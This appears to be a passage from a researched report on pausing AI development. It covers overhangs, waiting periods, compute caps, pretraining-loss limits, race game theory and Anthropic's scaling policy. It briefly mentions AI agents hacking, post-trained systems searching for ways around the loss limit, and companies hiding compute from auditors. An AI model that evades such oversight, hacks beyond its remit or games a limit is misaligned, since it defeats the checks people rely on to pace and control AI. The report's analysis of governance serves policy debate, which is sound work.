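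Catching up fully also takes money. Without a pause, spending on the largest training run would grow about twelvefold in two years. Cheaper chips alone would let developers use only 2.2 times as much compute for the same price, which is worth about 4 points. Investors would have to fund the rest of a training run 25 times larger than any before it.

### Algorithms that need scale

The table assumes that better software is equally useful at every scale, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Most of the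 historical gain seemed to come from two changes that help large models much more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Ho finds this persuasive but not conclusive. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions extend to models trained with 10²³.

If algorithms need scale, a limit on training runs holds capability down more firmly while it lasts, but the jump afterwards could be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version as a formula:

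**C = min(A, T) × T**

C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only while A is below T. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and, without a pause, would both reach 25 after two years, making C 625. If a limit holds T at 1, C stays at 1 however good the algorithms become. If A has still reached 25 when the limit ends, a developer that can afford the compute takes C from 1 to 625 in one step.

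However, researchers may not be able to find those algorithms without large training runs to test them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that the field produced algorithms suited to large scales because it was scaling up. In that case, A also stays at 1 during the pause, and lifting the limit raises C only to 25. That is halfway back to the old trend on the table's logarithmic scale.

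### Later, but faster

After every version of the pause in the table, AI is at or below the level it would have reached without a pause, so a return to the old trend can't make dangerous AI arrive any sooner. But it can shorten the time people have with the systems that come just before the dangerous ones. A comment under Belrose's essay describes the result as "powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened".

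How much this matters depends on where the danger begins. Suppose developers return to the old trend within six months after the pause ends.

- If AI becomes dangerous at an index of 175, it gets there in 8 months without the pause and 19 months with it. Progress is slower than usual at that point, so nobody loses any experience.
- If the dangerous level is 190, AI gets there in 27 months instead of 21. But the last ten points before that level take less than 3 months instead of almost 9.
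- If the dangerous level is 215, AI gets there in 42 months either way. The pause buys no delay, but progress has returned to its normal speed well before the danger.

The pause involves a trade-off only in the middle case, where it gives researchers 24.7 ordinary months instead of 12 but cuts their time during the last ten points from 8.6 months to 2.5. Suppose a month of safety research during the last ten points is worth v ordinary months. The pause then leaves researchers worse off only if v is greater than about 2.1.

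Late research could plausibly be worth more than twice as much as early research, so the overhang argument deserves consideration. But it depends on how quickly developers catch up. If they take a year to return to the trend, v has to exceed 2.8 for the argument to hold, and if they take two years, it has to exceed 4.2. If progress only resumes at its old pace, the pause only adds time.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that critics of a pause often don't say whether they think an overhang makes the pause harmful or just less helpful than it looks. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if most alignment progress comes from studying models close to superhuman ability and the rebound is fast enough to leave alignment further behind at each level of capability. Many people who believe the first condition holds expect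 the final approach to superintelligence to last only a couple of years even without a pause. For a pause to shorten that period much, developers would have to use up the overhang in a few months, or a year at most.

The post also points out that nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. Skipping a pause now to have more time with stronger models works badly if AI becomes dangerous sooner than expected. If AI would have become dangerous during the pause, the pause postpones that danger whatever happens afterwards.

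### Could a pause push AI above the old trend?

A pause would do more obvious harm if it left AI more advanced than it would have been without one. This might happen, for example, if developers saved money during the pause and spent it on a larger training run afterwards. Suppose a developer trains one large model a year. This year's costs $1 billion, next year's would cost $3.5 billion and the one after that $12.25 billion. A two-year pause cancels the $3.5 billion run, and adding all of that money to the third run increases its budget by 29%. Under the table's assumptions, the extra spending is worth 1.3 points, or about a month of progress. The gain is small because spending grows so quickly that the savings are small compared with the cost of the next run.

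The effect of new entrants is harder to assess. A limit stops the leading developers from advancing while others catch up, so more companies may be ready to train frontier models when it ends. The added competition could make developers rush and take less care. It would push capability above the old trend only if it attracted much more money, or if the companies pooled what they had learned.

A government that lifts its pause because a foreign rival has alarmed it might fund a crash programme. But to be a year ahead of the old trend, developers would need 15 times as much effective compute as they would have had without the pause. Anyone who thinks a pause would have this effect needs to explain where the chips would come from.

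### Would developers really catch up?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman breaks the dispute into four questions:

- When a leading developer resumes larger training runs, does it return to where it would have been, or only to its old rate of progress?
- Do governments lift the limit suddenly or gradually, and can developers evade it?
- How much does AI progress itself speed up further progress?
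- How bad is progress that comes late but fast?

He thinks the answer to the first question lies between the two possibilities, and suggests imagining a training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's. If the resulting model would have been much weaker than GPT-4, then compute alone is not enough, and developers with plenty of stored chips would still have to rediscover everything else.

On the third question, a full catch-up is less likely because a pause interrupts work that helps later progress. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, produce useful data and help with the research itself. On the fourth question, Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models and a clearer idea of what they are facing. He adds that smoother progress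 would help governments and auditors prepare.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that if large training runs stop, companies have less reason to pay for better chips, new factories, software tools and staff. Many of these take time to rebuild, and some must be rebuilt in a fixed order. The post cites the shortage of AI chips in 2023 as evidence that several bottlenecks would remain after a pause.

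That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because developers need vast numbers of chips to run the models they already have. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. A ban on large training runs alone would leave much of this demand in place, and developers could move chips from serving customers to training when the ban ended.

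Developers could not quickly scale up training after a pause if they had stopped building data centres during it, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major upgrade to a chip factory. The size of the overhang therefore depends a good deal on whether investors keep funding construction during the pause.

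The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that chips would pile up during a pause. In an essay against pausing, Leicht listed the small size of today's overhang among the reasons to think AI development is going well, and warned that a pause could throw such advantages away. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* answers that stored chips hardly matter next to the speed-up that will come when AI systems take over AI research. This may be right, though stored chips could also run more automated researchers. Leicht replied that the current building boom probably could not survive a pause. Some chips would go to other uses, and developers would look for different routes to advanced AI, perhaps with governments in charge. If so, the overhang would be smaller because fewer chips would be bought. Leicht worries that the search for advanced AI would then restart in worse conditions.

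### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses tend to store up sudden jumps, there should be examples in the history of technology. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for them in several hundred graphs from two collections of data, one with 135 records of how the cost or output of a technology changed over time and another with 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then a burst of growth back to the old trend. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

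The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war turned industry to other work, and hardly resumed until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car took the record, speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite get back to the old trend, and another pause followed.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, not outside forces. Heninger could not find good figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after US Prohibition. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. A reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as another example. Heninger found some sign of an overhang in the American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, but judged the data too unreliable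 to use. He also thought that a navy's size depends mainly on whether its country expects a war.

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He suggested that this is because governments seldom remove a restriction completely, investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked, and demand for an input falls when one of its main users has to stop.

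The survey is better evidence against a general rule that pauses lead to jumps than against an overhang in AI. Few technologies have gone through a pause of the right kind, so a lack of examples is weak evidence. AI Impacts also published a reader's objection that AI may be a special case. The reader argues that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, but progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

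The objection is reasonable, but over two years cheaper chips account for only about 4 of the 17 points in the largest jump in the table. They would matter much more over ten years. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much chip performance after a decade, compared with the 16 times Belrose expected. Jet engines also had a large market of their own while nobody was building faster cars, whereas AI developers are the main customers for AI chips.

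### Designing a pause that stores up less

The table describes a limit on the size of training runs, which Stein-Perlman calls the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang. Other policy designs would create less of an overhang.

If governments limit the production of AI chips, developers have no growing stock of chips to put to use when the limit ends. They could still move existing chips into training, so the largest runs might keep growing for a time. After the limit ended, training compute would take years to rise because chipmakers would have to expand their factories and developers would have to build data centres. Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument clearly does not apply to policies that raise the cost of compute.

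Such policies may lose their effect over time, however. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), estimates that even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive to produce, continued progress could bring costs back down within a decade. A limit on production would work longer if it also slowed research on better chips.

Raising the limit gradually deals with the jump more directly. Suppose that after the two-year pause, governments let the maximum size of a training run grow fivefold a year, its old rate. The index then rises from 177 at the usual 14 points a year, and AI stays about 14 months behind the old trend while that schedule holds. If the maximum instead grows tenfold a year, AI progresses about a quarter faster than usual and takes more than four and a half years to catch up. Stein-Perlman likewise prefers a limit that rises gradually, or safety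 tests for large training runs, to a limit that expires all at once.

The difficulty is political, because Belrose expects governments to lift a pause in a rush, while Barnett expects them to hesitate. Barnett argues that a longer pause creates a larger overhang, that people will see the jump coming, and that governments may therefore extend the pause repeatedly or end it very slowly. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. A pause can't both end too suddenly and never end, so the two objections need different safeguards. A government worried about a rush can write a schedule of rising limits into the law at the start, and one worried about a permanent ban can set the conditions under which each increase takes effect. Shorter pauses run less risk of either outcome, and the delays of a few weeks that developers announced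 in 2026 leave little time for an overhang to build up.

Limiting research as well as training would reduce the overhang in algorithms. But limits on research are much harder to enforce, because researchers can test ideas on a modest number of chips and publish them anywhere. Barnett thinks a complete halt to algorithmic progress would require worldwide surveillance and restrictions on free speech. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains depend on scale, a limit on training alone would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers couldn't scale up.

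Research limits could also hold back safety work, as Belrose warned, if scientists need official permission for any experiment that might improve capabilities. A government could limit the damage by letting alignment researchers study the strongest existing models while it restricts experiments meant to make training more efficient. Where the two kinds of work overlap, as they did in training on human feedback, officials would have to choose between letting a little more capability build up and losing some of the safety research the pause was supposed to make time for.

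## How much time do short or partial pauses buy?

A delay of a few weeks leaves little time for an overhang to build up, but it may also leave little time for safety work. The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays dangerous AI, because developers usually stop one activity and carry on with others. According to recent forecasts, a six-week halt to one activity may delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, while a 60-day wait on another may delay it by four months.

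### What Anthropic delayed

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two voluntary steps, and its chief executive proposed a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause but argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training (post-training) turns it into a useful assistant. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its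 staff could keep looking for better algorithms and improving the models they had.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reflects how far the delay sets Anthropic back, which may be very different from how much everyone else gains from it. Two commenters under StanislavKrym's post, neither with evidence, discussed whether it set Anthropic back even that much. One wondered whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. The other replied that after such a public promise, somebody inside would probably expose a fake delay.

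Anthropic will also try out a required 14-day wait between finishing a new model and using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen it substantially. He hopes to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

As Lifland quotes it, the proposed rule restricts only the use of a new model to make future models more capable. Researchers could still use the previous model for that purpose. They could also start training the next model, and the company could sell the new model to customers.

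annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a stricter version. A company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the clock starts. Until the time is up, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may go on training it. annawang leaves training alone for two reasons: a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and it would let unused algorithms pile up. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of AI agents.

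### What the forecasts say

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model. In the model, better AI systems speed up AI research, and faster research produces better systems. Lifland reports how long each measure would delay two milestones: an AI system that can fully automate AI research at the level of the best human researchers, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

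In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. The table shows their results next to Lifland's.

| Measure | AI research (Lifland) | White-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

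The model estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods would not provide that much time.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he calls them highly uncertain. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI system. The two sets of results agree well, but they come from the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both.

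ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much can hang on one assumption. In the AI Futures model, the "research taste" of AI systems, meaning their judgement about research, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin separated out one part of that judgement, the ability to tell whether a good test result will be worth anything in the real world. If this part improves only a sixth as fast, the automation of white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That shift of 20 months is several times longer than any delay in the table. The delays may still be more reliable than the dates, because each is the difference between two runs of one model, but they also depend on how much AI systems speed up research.

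### Why a wait can gain more or less than its own length

An invented example shows why a single six-week halt gains days while a repeated two-week wait gains a month. Suppose a company builds a series of models. Each model takes as much research as the staff could do in six months at today's speed, and each doubles the speed of research once the staff can use it. The table compares letting the staff use each model immediately with making them wait two months.

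| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | month 6 | month 6 | none |
| Second | month 9 | month 10 | 1 month |
| Third | month 10.5 | month 12.5 | 2 months |
| Fourth | month 11.25 | month 14 | 2.75 months |

During the first wait the staff carry on with their old tools at half the speed they could have had, so they lose one month out of two. In general, if a wait lasts w and the new model would have made research g times as fast:

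**Time lost = w × (1 − 1/g)**

A single wait therefore always delays progress by less than its own length. The total delay grows because the company has to wait again after every model, and it exceeds two months by the fourth model. Lifland's results follow the same pattern. The earlier milestone moves by roughly the length of the wait, and the later one by about twice as much.

The formula also helps to explain why the pretraining delay has such a small effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have found in the meantime. They lose six weeks of help from a better model. If that model would have made research only 5% to 8% faster, the formula gives a loss of two to three days out of 42. The loss doesn't compound, because the delay happens only once.

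Longer waits also give diminishing returns. In the example, a two-week wait delays the fourth model by 1.5 times the length of the wait, while a two-month wait delays it by slightly less than 1.5 times. The ratio falls because the company can by then build a new model in under two months, so it finishes the fourth before it is allowed to use the third. Gould and Bostock's figures show the same pattern, with a 14-day wait causing a delay 2.6 times as long and a 60-day wait causing one 2.1 times as long.

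### Limiting computing power for research

A company can absorb a waiting period because it still has its researchers, older models and chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that AI companies spend on capabilities research. Before the limits begin, companies would start regularly publishing how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid feedback between AI and AI research, by about a year.

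*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives some independent support for targeting research compute. It examines a report that attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research speed-up to AI itself. After allowing for the extra chips the company had probably given its researchers, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a cut from 64% to 15% would slow progress to 52% of its former pace if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be greater in practice, because AI systems do some of that labour and run on the same chips.

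But a cap set as a share of a company's computing power allows more computing as the total grows. In the AI Futures model, computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, 15% of a company's chips would do as much work after 17 months as 64% do today.

A company could also cheat. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about two methods: doing the research on outside chips that the company has not declared, and labelling capabilities research as something else. The second could happen without deliberate lying, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capabilities research. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

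Waiting periods have the same weakness. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade nearly any restriction on research by using chips that nobody monitors. For example, it could promise not to use its new model for 90 days but run it in a data centre the auditors don't know about.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The cap slows research at once, while waits matter more later on. In the example above, a wait did nothing to the first model and delayed the fourth by almost three months.

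### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit on the models themselves, based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss generally goes with a more capable model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this figure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central idea, which is that developers would commit not to cross a set limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

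Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's models are approaching that range much faster than they used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to figures that OpenAI published for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.7 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes six or seven weeks at the new one, so a small disagreement about where to set the limit now changes the timing much less than it would have in 2025.

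Companies could meet the limit without giving up much capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example in which a developer builds a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score, even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. A company could also meet the limit by switching to a different training objective, which might not even count as cheating.

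Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim also notes that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. Testers can fix this fairly easily by giving every model the same text and measuring the loss per character.

The larger gap is that the limit would not cover post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could fully automate AI research just by post-training today's pretrained models. The resulting systems could then search for other ways around the limit. The researchers still support the proposal because they expect developers to notice blatant cheating and tighten the standard. However, they think other measures would slow AI more.

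### Time and safety work

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it well, and some safety gains need no extra time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research early on does not change when new capabilities arrive, but in Gan's main scenario it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

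Gan limits how much service customers can lose and how late each capability can arrive. These limits exclude multi-year delays from the model, so its results aren't evidence that long pauses are useless. They do suggest that a short slowdown should come with a commitment to spend more on safety. The company in Larsen and Dean's example partly does this. When it reduces capabilities research, most of the freed computing power goes to customers, but the share for other research rises from 4% to 11%.

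### When a pause does the most good

A month's delay may be worth more at one stage of AI development than at another. Bostrom divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until developers have a system ready to launch as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and the launch.

Bostrom expects safety work to go at a moderate pace in Phase 1, because researchers don't yet know what the final system will look like. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it in confinement and use its abilities to help them. He calls the result a "safety windfall". He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress. Progress would then return to roughly its old pace for several years and eventually become very slow.

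Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after the system is ready. In some scenarios Bostrom would even speed up Phase 1, so that researchers reach the windfall sooner. When he adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, developers do better to launch once the evidence is good enough than to pick a date in advance. A fixed 60-day wait doesn't allow this, but a wait that an agency had the power to extend could.

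Bostrom's preference for short pauses depends heavily on his person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching at once would lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Bostrom treats this as a simple starting point, and his later models allow for safety progress and for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

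The person-affecting view changes the result of the second section's rule, which is to wait until the risk of launching falls to d/(d + r). Here d is the yearly danger that superintelligence would remove, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching. For people alive today with 40 years of life left, d is about 2.5% a year. While safety work roughly halves the risk each year (r = 50%), they should wait until it falls to about 5%. Once progress slows to 5% a year, they should launch at any risk below 33%. Someone who cares only about human survival, and puts the yearly chance of extinction from other causes at 0.1%, would wait until the risk fell to 0.2% in the first case and 2% in the second.

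Bostrom also assumes the windfall, though he gives good reasons to expect one, and Belrose made a similar point when she argued that alignment research needs strong models. But his argument for waiting until Phase 2 also requires that the system does little harm before its launch, and that developers recognise when to stop and are willing to do so. Systems well short of AGI can already cause trouble, as the hacking by OpenAI's agents showed. A developer that uses a new model to build the next one takes some of the risk long before a public launch.

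Some people already want a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If they are right about the timing, a plan to wait for Phase 2 could easily fail. In the invented example above, an unrestricted company finishes its fourth model about three weeks after its third, and few governments could agree on a pause that quickly.

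Pausing too early could reduce public support for a later pause, but a waiting period partly avoids having to choose between pausing early and pausing late. A government can enact one now, and its effect is small while AI contributes little to research and grows as AI contributes more. It also gives safety researchers some of Bostrom's windfall with every new model. Under Amodei's wording, they could use the model immediately, while capabilities researchers had to keep using the old one.

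### Weak or harmful?

No partial measure makes dangerous AI arrive sooner in any of these forecasts. But the measures are weak by their own supporters' standards. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Larsen and Dean say even the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

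Within a single company, such a measure is most likely to do harm through a rebound when the restriction ends. Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI builds up unused resources: chips under a cap, algorithms under a limit on loss, and models under a waiting period. The waiting period builds up the least, because the models it holds back are at most a few months old. A company freed from a 15% cap could quadruple its computing power for capabilities research almost overnight, so the cap, which buys the most time, also has the greatest need to be lifted gradually.

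The six-week delay is harder to judge because it gains only two or three days, which a minor side effect could cancel. If Anthropic fell behind a less careful rival, for example, that might easily outweigh the gain. The case for the delay therefore depends on the work Anthropic does during it. If its next model is better aligned and its weights are harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even though they hardly slow AI.

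## Does slowing down alone help or hurt?

A developer that slows down may lose its place to somebody less careful. People raise this objection to almost any unilateral slowdown, in which one company or country slows its AI development without a matching commitment from its rivals. The argument has four premises:

- Rivals will carry on at full speed.
- The rival who takes the lead will be less careful.
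- A developer at the frontier has influence over safety, which it loses if it falls behind.
- One developer's restraint does not slow anybody else.

A unilateral slowdown backfires only if it puts a less careful developer in the lead or makes the developer that slowed down lose influence it was using well. Either condition can hold for companies but not for countries.

### Two countries in a race

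In Carlsmith's example in the second section, the chance of extinction is 50% if the safer of two countries builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Slowing down alone is the worst option for the safer country because the rival then builds it first.

Each country also cares about who leads the world afterwards. Suppose a country values survival at 100 if it leads, 50 if the other country leads, and 75 if neither rushes. Extinction is worth zero, and if both rush, each is equally likely to lead. The table gives each country's expected value, with the safer country's first.

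| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer country rushes** | 35, 32.5 | 50, 25 |
| **Safer country holds back** | 20, 40 | 67.5, 67.5 |

The safer country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes (35 against 20) or holds back (67.5 against 50), and the same is true for the rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after a hare instead.

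People more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if joint restraint lowers the risk only to 50%. Each country then gets 37.5 if both hold back, and either could get more by rushing alone.

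Countries need penalties or rewards that change what each wants to do to escape a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt they only need enough confidence that the other will hold back. With the values in the table, the safer country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will. The rival needs only a 21% chance, because it gains less by winning a race that it would probably not survive. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its rival will rush gives the rival a reason to rush.

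He also describes a government that fits neither game because it thinks the danger is imaginary. It will rush no matter what others do, and it would not want a joint slowdown even if someone could guarantee one.

### When slowing down alone is safer

The 60% result depends on the rival being less careful. If the risk is 50% whoever wins, slowing down alone doesn't change the chance of extinction, though the country that slows down still gives up the lead. If the rival is more careful, slowing down alone makes everyone safer.

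The result also depends on the race ending when somebody wins. Suppose instead that both countries build superintelligence, and that whether one project fails doesn't affect whether the other does. The chance that at least one goes wrong is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. If the safer country drops out, the risk falls to 60%. Even if the two projects tend to fail for the same reasons, the risk from both is still at least 60%, the risk from the rival's project alone. So in this example, slowing down alone raises the risk of extinction only if the winner can stop or contain the loser's project. Carlsmith notes that if each project adds enough risk, each country should go slowly whatever the other does.

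Slowing down first might also persuade the rival to follow. Suppose the safer country is sure to win if it keeps going, so the risk is 50%. If it slows down and the rival follows with probability x, the risk is 10x + 60(1 − x) percent, which is below 50% if x is more than 20%.

The country might also get an agreement without slowing down first. If there is a 30% chance of that, the risk from carrying on falls to 38%, and x has to be more than 44%, rather than 20%, for slowing down to be safer. A lot therefore depends on whether slowing down first makes a leader more or less able to get others to agree.

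### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic used to have a policy of slowing down alone if it had to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

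The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
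- Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which keeping the old promise would have had the greatest downside and the argument against a unilateral pause is strongest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations.

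Holden Karnofsky, whose ranking of pauses appeared in the first section, now works at Anthropic and led the revision. He gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and says he never thought it was a good idea for responsible companies to slow down while others don't. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

Karnofsky also thinks the old promise did harm even before any pause. If Anthropic's staff had judged that a model crossed certain lines, the company would have had to stop, which would have hurt it badly and done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed those lines, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A half-measure can therefore backfire regardless of what rivals do, because a company that must stop when it finds danger has a reason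 not to find it. A law that required companies to stop when a model is dangerous would create the same pressure, so the problem is as much a reason to use outside assessors as to drop the promise.

Karnofsky also objects to a company committing in advance to pause alone because he expects AI companies to spend a long time unable to show whether a risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people to make certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would treat a pause during such a period as a false alarm, though he accepts that a lone pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option.

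Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has family ties to its leadership, so he has an interest in the company not having to stop. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside Anthropic.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They write that more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products now comes from its own AI, Claude. They think the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. One company could pause immediately, they say, but that would only change who is in front and wouldn't start the wider discussion that is missing. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

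Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a useful pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

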